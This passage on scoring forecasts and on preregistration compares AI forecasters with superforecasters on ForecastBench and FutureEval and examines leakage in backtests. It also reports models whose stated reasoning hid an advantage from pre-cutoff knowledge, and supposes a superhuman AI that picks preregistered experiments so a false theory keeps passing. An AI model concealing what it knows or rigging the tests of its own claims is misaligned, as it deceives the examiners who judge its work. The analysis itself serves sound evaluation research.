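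Counting correct calls isn't a proper score, because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. Calibration, where events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, is also a poor measure by itself. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, but her forecast is more useful and her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

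An average Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and always predicts it will average 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Tournaments therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or adjust for difficulty when the questions differ.

### The first superforecasters

The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, had several university-led teams compete to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who led the project with Barbara Mellers, reported that it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

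The project called the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to Tetlock, about 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, which would be very unlikely if they had got there by luck. *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026 by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that its randomised trials found teams consistently better than individuals.

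Like CASP's assessors, the organisers went by scores alone and did not have to decide whose reasoning about Syria or the euro was sound.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them.

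Each round contains 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. These are more often about one-off events, for which past figures are less useful.

The human side of the comparison is much smaller. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters, who made a single set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the two sides never forecast the same events. To compare them on market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's.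 The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too large to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. The evidence for a lead is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

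Good Judgment objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline stayed at its 2024 level. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally depend on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses. The institute had already acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

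The old baseline could also make the AI systems look worse than they are. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, a forecaster now needs more skill to beat the price by the same margin. The mix of questions seems to matter less. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is far from 0 or 1, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their result by only 0.0006.

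### Beating the market price or copying it

Good Judgment's other objection is to the market prices that ForecastBench gives participants, which date from ten days before their forecasts are due. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An AI can build up a good record by mostly repeating the price, but that record is then evidence that the market is reliable. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some cited them when explaining their forecasts.

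Dominus measured how much the supplied market price helps. On the benchmark's scale for market questions, always answering 50% scores 50 points and copying the price scores 70.9. The organisers' own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had just copied it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

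Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 were significantly worse. Before correcting for the number of tests, two were significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). After the correction, none was. The correction is necessary because some forecasters will look good by luck when many are tested. About 90 of the entries might have been as good as the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better.

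Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the benchmark before any results existed. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading, and the August data include the results that had put it in the lead.

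The test was also somewhat harder than its headline suggests. Dominus compared the forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question and more accurate. An entry could therefore improve on the price it received and still fail. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than they would have by copying the supplied price, though some of them will have been lucky. So the analysis shows that most AI systems add nothing to the market, while the evidence that the best ones add something is still limited.

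The market is a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The study found that events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, but that there were biases in some highly consequential areas.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its own explanation, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.005 better than that of a 93% forecast. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a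 year, so such a test provides little evidence.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval avoids several of these problems because people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026 the bots had 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, chosen by Metaculus for their records on its platform, answered 99 of them. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and Metaculus hid the whole discussion to keep the bots from copying it.

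Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Choosing them on the 99 shared questions would have favoured whichever bots had been lucky there. For a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The organisers then compared the teams using the logarithmic score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

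A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
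| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave an outcome a 50% chance and the professionals gave it 61%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 50% and the professionals gave it 50.1%. Within about a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to level with them.

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table is estimated from that p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. Either side could therefore be several points ahead without the tournament showing it. However, the improvement since spring 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

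The professionals still had an edge as individuals. Four of the ten finished above every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots were competitive. When Wilson combined all 274 into a team, it scored −12.08.

Good Judgment's complaint about how superforecasters had to work on ForecastBench largely doesn't apply to these results. The Metaculus professionals had recent questions, three days for each and colleagues to debate with, and the best bots still matched them. In July Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led by a large margin. That was true of the tournaments up to spring 2025, but not of the 2026 results, which were published in September and December.

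Open competitions have produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but the standings changed his mind. Reports of trading profits are weaker evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays a company founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but nobody knows how many other people gave a bot $35 to bet and lost it. Even in a tournament, a forecaster can come first through a few large, correlated bets.

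Bots can also exploit a scoring system in ways that people can't easily match. Some FutureEval questions asked for a probability distribution over a number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The software treated the number as continuous, so some bot-makers raised their scores without improving their forecasts by putting all their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. People couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their distributions on a screen. When the organisers found such cases, they converted the questions to a format that allowed only whole numbers.

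### Backtests and their leaks

A live tournament takes months, so developers who want to compare two versions of a program quickly often run a backtest, in which a model "forecasts" past events as if from an earlier date. This brings back the problem of leakage, which is unusually hard to solve with an AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the material a system looks up from leakage through its training data. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can also leak the answer.

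When a model is tested on past questions whose answers are already known, called a backtest, it can sometimes deduce an answer from the fact that the question has been resolved. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the researcher already has the answer in 2025, it must be no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 had resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

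Some researchers generate questions from old news articles, which causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset built this way was whether someone would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. By picking up on such shortcuts, even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

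Web search can also leak later information into a backtest. Forecasting systems need recent news, so researchers tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. But a website may update a page without changing its date, or show new headlines beside an old article. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from before that month. One result, apparently dated January 2024, mentioned the prize.

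Even search results that contain only old pages can reveal information about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

Paleka and colleagues illustrated this problem with examples, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) has since measured it in two search engines, using about 390 resolved questions for each. Google's date filter let through at least one page with important later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

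A second filter that reads the pages can remove most of these leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a system with such a filter and an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed it. Of these, 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cutoff. A forecasting program may read dozens of pages for each question. If it reads 50 and the leaks are spread randomly, about half of all questions will have at least one. The real damage should be smaller, because not every later fact reveals the answer and leaks probably cluster on a few questions.

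### Can a model forget what it knows?

Researchers could do without web searches, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. The safe limit for test questions is the model's release date, with only later events included. The training cutoff, the date at which the training data supposedly ends, is less reliable. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. When one version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 was asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, its answer was that it knew of none. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not prove that this was leakage from after the stated cutoff, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

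Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared how models forecast events before their training cutoffs, when told to ignore what they knew, with how they forecast events after the cutoffs. It found that the models kept a systematic advantage on events before the cutoffs even when their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, so a person checking that reasoning would not have noticed the problem.

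Researchers also can't just ask a model which facts it knows and leave those out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tried this with financial data. GPT-5 answered that it did not know the closing price of Intel's shares in January 2021, then picked the correct figure, $55.51, from four options, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Over the whole test, GPT-5 answered correctly on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't.

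Another common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that a sudden drop reveals memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that is supposed to indicate leakage. This can happen without leakage because a model's knowledge goes out of date after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the test includes.

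Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction w of the way from the original forecast to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier score.

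Zhang and Stadie planted leaks to check their methods. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about past forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. They also varied the number of documents per question from none to 64. With no documents, the two copies did equally well. One document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench by 0.017, so a few news reports in the training data could create or hide a difference of about that size between people and AI.

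Researchers can estimate leakage if they have clean forecasts to compare with, such as those a related model made before the events. Zhang and Stadie used such archived forecasts and found a drop of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's performance at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage before that date. They found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but their tests would probably have missed anything smaller than about 0.05.

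Backtests can still help developers choose which of two versions to enter in a tournament, but they are a poor basis for trusting an AI that is better than its examiners. A more capable system can probably infer more about the outcome from a stray headline or an oddly chosen question, and the examiners are less likely to notice. Live questions avoid this problem because the outcome hasn't happened when the AI makes its forecast. The AI may still copy other forecasters, but organisers can hide those forecasts, as Metaculus does, or measure how much the AI improves on them.

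### When no person does better

If AI forecasters keep improving, they will soon be clearly better than the best people. Scoring will still work, because anyone can look up the outcome and square the difference between it and the forecast probability. But people will no longer be able to judge how good a forecast should have been.

The reason lies in the formula for the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q now stands for the best probability anyone could have given with the information available. The first term is the forecaster's avoidable error, and the second is uncertainty that nobody could have removed. Outcomes let us estimate the sum but not its parts. Suppose an AI gives 50% to each of 100 events, and 50 of them happen. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.25. Its record would be the same whether the events were like coin tosses, so that no forecaster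 could have expected to do better, or the available information would have let a cleverer forecaster score near zero.

Comparison with superforecasters has so far given only a partial measure of how close an AI's forecasts are to the best possible. If superforecasters score 0.08 on a set of questions, where lower is better, and an AI scores 0.12, we know that better forecasts were possible. If the AI scores 0.06, we can no longer tell from the superforecasters' result whether it is near the limit or still far from it. An AI that beat them while forecasting less well than it could would still look impressive. The institute similarly says that ForecastBench still has room for progress, because the superforecasters' median is a reference point that AI systems may exceed.

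The benchmark's published scale can't serve as the missing standard, because it depends on which questions are in the pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the other questions in the pool, which had become harder on average.

People can still compare an AI's forecasts with market prices, but as more traders use AI, the price becomes partly another AI forecast. They can also compare one AI with another on the same questions. If a second system does reliably better, the first was falling short. If none does, the first may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or all of them may be missing the same thing.

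## What does preregistration fix in advance, and has it made findings more reliable?

CASP checks predictions against laboratory results, and forecasting tournaments check them against later events. But most scientific theories need a test that nobody would otherwise carry out, such as giving a drug to some patients and a placebo to others. Usually the researcher who holds the theory designs the test, collects the data and analyses them. Preregistration is meant to stop that researcher from adjusting the prediction to fit the result.

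### What goes into a plan

Researchers file their plans with a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov for medical trials or the Open Science Framework, which serves many fields. A complete plan covers the hypothesis, the results that would count against it, the design, the number of participants, the measurements, the rules for excluding observations and the statistical test. The registry keeps the original plan, sometimes hidden for an embargo period, so that readers can compare it with the published article.

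Experiments seldom go entirely to plan. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, describes a hypothetical researcher who means to study 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. Her plan has no rule for sleeping babies. If she has not yet seen the results, she can add one to the registry without harm. If she has, she should report the change and her reasons so that readers can judge how much it matters. Researchers can also register a decision tree, which fixes in advance what they will do if, say, the data are badly skewed. They may still explore the data in unplanned ways, as long as they label this as exploration.

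In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the data exist. If the reviewers find the question worthwhile and the method sound, the editor promises to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers keep to the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals have adopted it. With ordinary preregistration, by contrast, researchers decide for themselves whether the plan is good enough and whether to publish a disappointing result.

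### From drug trials to psychology

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients. They only later realised that registries could also reveal trials whose disappointing results nobody had published, according to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*. Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, used an early version of the registered report. Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019).

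Mainstream psychologists took up preregistration after 2011. That year, a leading journal published nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which seemed to show that people could sense future events. Many other psychologists used similar methods, so anyone who doubted his conclusion had reason to doubt theirs too. When other researchers later repeated 100 published psychology experiments, only 36 of the repetitions found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97 of the originals.

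*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) explained how honest researchers could produce false positives. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a researcher who studies effects that do not exist should get a false positive in one study out of 20. But that rate holds only if each study runs a single planned test. Researchers make many choices about what to measure, when to stop collecting data and whom to exclude, often after looking at the data. Simmons and colleagues called these choices researcher degrees of freedom.

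One study simulated experiments in which no effect existed, using 15,000 random samples for each case, and counted how often a researcher could still find a statistically significant effect.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one planned test) | 5% |
| Measure two outcomes and report either, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 more if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
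| Ignore gender, adjust for it, or look for a difference between men and women | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four of the above | 60.7% |

The combined figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three ways of using the outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of treating gender and four ways of comparing conditions make 72 possible analyses. If these were independent, at least one would be significant 97.5% of the time. The analyses overlap heavily because they use the same people, but the rate is still over 60%.

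To illustrate the point, Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment on 20 students. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). The adjustment was one of several choices that the experimenters had left open.

Flexibility lowers a test's severity, the probability that the test would have exposed a claim as false if it was false. By these numbers, one planned test exposes a false claim 95% of the time, but a researcher who uses all four freedoms exposes it only 39% of the time. The published paper may report one significant result in the same words in either case, so readers can't tell which kind of test the claim passed without a record of the plan.

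### Are registered findings more reliable?

The largest change came in heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

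Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance, and this probably made a difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, nearly the same share as before 2000.

However, every later trial in this sample was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the possibility that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, because the share using a placebo had hardly changed. They could not so easily rule out a shortage of good new heart drugs. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin required only that registration came before publication,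 so some researchers may have filed their plans with the trial well under way. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference for new cancer drugs, where registered trials were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

In psychology, the strongest evidence concerns registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary articles.

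The figure of 96% is too high to be a faithful record of what psychologists find. If a share h of the hypotheses they test is true, and a study detects a true effect with probability w, the share of significant results should be

h × w + (1 − h) × 0.05.

For 96% of results to be positive, at least about 96% of the hypotheses must be true, and studies must detect at least about 96% of true effects. If only 20% of the hypotheses are true, the estimate for cognitive psychology that Syrjänen cites, even studies that never missed a true effect would get positive results only 24% of the time. Choi reports a similar argument from Scheel's team. This reasoning shows that ordinary articles leave out or embellish a great deal. It doesn't show that the registered report format accounts for the whole gap in positive results between the two kinds of article, because researchers may prefer registered reports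 for hypotheses they already doubt.

Ordinary preregistration, in which nobody has to approve the plan, has a much weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year, leaving out registered reports. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group but found neither. About 68% of results were positive in each group. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed, so drawing up a plan may improve a study even if it doesn't restrain the analysis.

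Detailed plans seem to work better than vague ones. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying out analyses until one is significant. They reported that registered studies as a whole showed no less p-hacking than unregistered ones, but that those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

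Parapsychology is an unusually good field for testing whether preregistration reduces false positives, because psychic powers probably don't exist, so most positive results are presumably false. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry at Edinburgh University whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost all of them. In the registered studies, 16% of hypotheses were supported (16 of 100), against 47% (95 of 204) in unregistered studies from the same journals. Johnson's early registered reports showed a similar difference, 8.4% against 28.4%. The 16% figure is still about three times the rate expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt suggest that some experiments may have let participants pick up ordinary clues, and that missing results may have distorted the figure, since 13 of the registry's 53 confirmatory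 studies were unfinished or abandoned.

So the clearest improvements in psychology and parapsychology come when someone other than the researcher examines the plan. But the studies showing this are observational. Researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways. A low rate of positive results is also only indirect evidence of reliability. A direct test would check whether other laboratories can repeat the registered findings.

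In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that a set of rigorous practices, including preregistration, had led to highly replicable discoveries. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the study measured replicability in unusual ways and had no control group, so it couldn't show that the practices were the cause. They also pointed out that the team had apparently not preregistered its main claim about the benefits of preregistration. Choi recounts that these objections led to the paper's retraction. The retraction removed what had looked like the most direct evidence that the practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail.

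### Broken plans, missing studies and late filings

One reason for the weak record of ordinary preregistration is that researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first articles in the journal *Psychological Science* to earn a badge for preregistration. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or because it lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis. Researchers followed the plan throughout in two of the remaining 27 studies and disclosed every departure in one more. In the other 24, they departed from the plan at least once without fully disclosing it.

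Some departures are trivial, as when one team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and reported it. But 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis. Both kinds of change can produce false positives, though Claesen's team could not tell whether anyone had used them for that purpose. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues later checked 300 studies and again found frequent undisclosed departures. In sports science, more than two-thirds of preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that was missing from the plan, according to *The Uptake of Preregistration*.

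Many registered studies are never made public. Ensinck and Lakens (2023), in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, followed up 169 studies at least four years after their registration on the OSF and found that 104 had been shared. They estimated that the figure for the whole registry was 58%. Researchers who had not shared their studies most often cited practical problems such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals. The plans for these studies still become public, because the OSF opens every plan after four years.

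Trial registration and reporting are more complete when the law requires them. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* examines 183 trials supporting new US drug approvals for heart disease and diabetes, before and after a law required companies to register trials and post results. Companies registered 70% of the trials before the law and 100% after it, and the share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 28% to 90%.

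The most serious abuse is registering a plan after the results are known, because the article then matches the plan and comparing the two reveals nothing wrong. Nobody knows how common this is. Claesen and colleagues intended to record whether researchers filed their plans during or after data collection, but found it infeasible.

Registered reports make it riskier to secretly collect data before submitting a plan, because reviewers often ask for changes to the design, and the data would then no longer fit the approved plan. A researcher who did this could still escape detection if the reviewers requested no changes that affected the data.

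### What is preregistration for?

The mixed evidence has led to a dispute about what preregistration is supposed to achieve. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that its purpose is to let other people judge how severe a test was. A plan shows readers which choices the researcher fixed in advance, but it does not make a test severe, since anyone can register a useless experiment.

Mayo, whose notion of severity Lakens adopts, endorsed this view in August 2026 in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*. She adds that severity explains when researchers can do without a plan. Suppose the police compare DNA from a crime scene with every profile in a database and find one match. They formed their hypothesis about the culprit by searching the data, which would be disastrous in a psychology experiment. But if the probability of a false match is one in a trillion, a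 search through ten million innocent people has only a one in 100,000 chance of producing a false match, so the test is severe despite the search. If the probability were one in a million, the same search would match about ten innocent people.

Mayo also sees a tension between preregistration and some Bayesian accounts of evidence. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with ten people in each group, tests for significance after every further pair of participants, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This produced false positives 22% of the time. Yet on the Bayesian accounts Mayo has in mind, the data provide the same evidence whether the researcher planned to stop there or stopped because the result looked good. If so, it is hard to see why the plan should matter once the data have been collected.

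I think Bayesian inference conflicts with preregistration less than it seems to, because a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule only if every observation is reported. A Bayesian who sees only one outcome measure out of five, or one study out of ten, is calculating from incomplete data, and a registry helps to reveal what is missing.

Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, doubts that it is needed even for judging severity. In *Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024), he points out that Popper's notion of severity, unlike Mayo's, depends on how surprising a result would be without the hypothesis. Scientists can debate that without knowing what the researcher had planned. For Mayo's notion, Rubin argues that a plan loses its value once researchers may depart from it in response to the data. A different sample would have prompted different departures, so nobody can calculate the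 true rate of false positives.

He is right that the exact rate becomes unknown, but readers can still learn something from a disclosed departure, which is much better than not knowing how many rules the researchers tried. In one study that Claesen's team checked, the researchers had excluded four participants under a rule they had not registered. They disclosed this and reported that including the four changed none of the results.

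Rubin also holds that researchers can show their integrity in other ways, such as by being open about what they did. Simmons and colleagues took a similar position in 2011, when they proposed that authors disclose every measure, condition and exclusion, though they acknowledged that this would not stop deliberate deception. In *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), they still wanted disclosure but put the most weight on preregistration. One reason to prefer preregistration, according to Nosek and colleagues, is that people who know a result tend to believe they would have predicted it, so even a sincere account of the original plan may be wrong.

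Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that the real problem is weak theories. As Maziarz summarises their view, a finding is credible if a good theory explains it, and following the rules of statistical testing can't make up for a bad theory. This is a fair criticism of a plan that predicts only that one group will score higher than another, since many theories would predict the same. A theory that implies an exact number leaves much less room for adjustment. But people can't judge a superhuman AI's theory, so they can't rely on the quality of its explanation.

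Choi argues that every form of predictivism supports preregistration, each for its own reason. In one of his examples, adapted from Lange, a researcher reports 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which looks like strong evidence of a hidden cause. But the registered plan was for 35 flips. The researcher left out the flips that spoiled the pattern, and readers can learn this only from the plan. Choi offers the argument as a justification in principle while the evidence on preregistration's actual effects remains unsettled. The argument also depends on researchers filing honest plans and readers checking them.

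### Choosing the result in advance

A preregistered plan can be biased even if the researcher follows it exactly. Nosek and colleagues mention a plan that lists several rules for excluding participants and says to stop at the first one that makes the result significant. Any reader would spot that bias, but Maziarz describes a subtler problem, which he calls pre-hacking. He argues that it would remain even if every plan were complete and every researcher followed their plan.

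His first premise is that science rewards novelty. Once journals have published a positive finding, they become more interested in articles that contradict it, so researchers benefit from getting a different result from their predecessors. He cites evidence that early replications of clinical trials contradict the original more often than chance would explain.

The second premise is that results depend on choices that experts consider equally defensible. One study identified nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a single kind of brain-imaging experiment, and the outcomes differed substantially. When many teams have analysed the same data, some have found significant effects in opposite directions. A review of 19 social science projects found that differences in experimental design matter about as much as differences in analysis.

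Maziarz concludes that researchers will register whichever defensible design seems likely to give them a publishable result. For example, a company testing a drug with noticeable side effects can compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that mimics those effects. The sugar pill may make the drug look better, because patients can guess which treatment they received. If many teams choose designs this way, the field will accumulate careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other.

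The conclusion follows for a field as a whole, but pre-hacking differs from p-hacking. If an effect is absent under every design and the tests are sound, choosing a design in advance can't raise the rate of false positives above 5%. The choice helps a researcher get a positive result only if designs really give different results. Sometimes the result is then true but narrow. Maziarz cites trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, which enrolled patients with a particular biological marker and found large benefits, while a later trial in other patients found none. The early findings were correct for the patients studied, but it would be a mistake to generalise from them. The sugar pill is a worse case because the design itself creates part of the apparent benefit. Registration doesn't prevent this, although it does let critics see the design.

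The first premise is also more doubtful than the second. In ordinary psychology articles, 96% support their first hypothesis, which would be odd if journals prized contradiction as much as Maziarz supposes. A preference for positive results still seems to be the stronger incentive, at least in psychology. But pre-hacking requires only that researchers want a particular result, for whatever reason.

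To get a particular result from a preregistered study, a researcher also has to know which design will produce it, and human researchers can usually only guess. A theorist who can simulate experiments before filing a plan has a much better chance of choosing such a design. Suppose a claimed effect is zero on average, but varies across 1,000 defensible designs by about as much as the random error of one experiment. A researcher who picks a design blindly will get a significant result in the wanted direction about 8% of the time. One who simulates all 1,000 and registers the most promising will succeed about 40% of the time if the simulated effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones, and nearly 90% of the time if the simulations are perfect.

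A superhuman AI might be very good at such simulations. Its registered predictions would then keep coming true, which would be evidence that it can foresee the results of experiments. But the model it used to choose the experiments might not agree with the theory it registered. The theory could be false in general and still pass every test, because the AI had chosen the cases where it holds. Drawing the design at random from a list of defensible ones would bring the success rate in the example back down to 8%.

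### The theorist as tester

Preregistration can show that a prediction came before the data, but it doesn't make the tester independent. In CASP, other people measure the protein's structure and score the predictions. In a typical preregistered experiment, the theorist chooses the question, recruits the participants, watches the data arrive and decides whether an odd case falls under an exclusion rule. A theorist who invents the data can still appear to have followed the plan perfectly.

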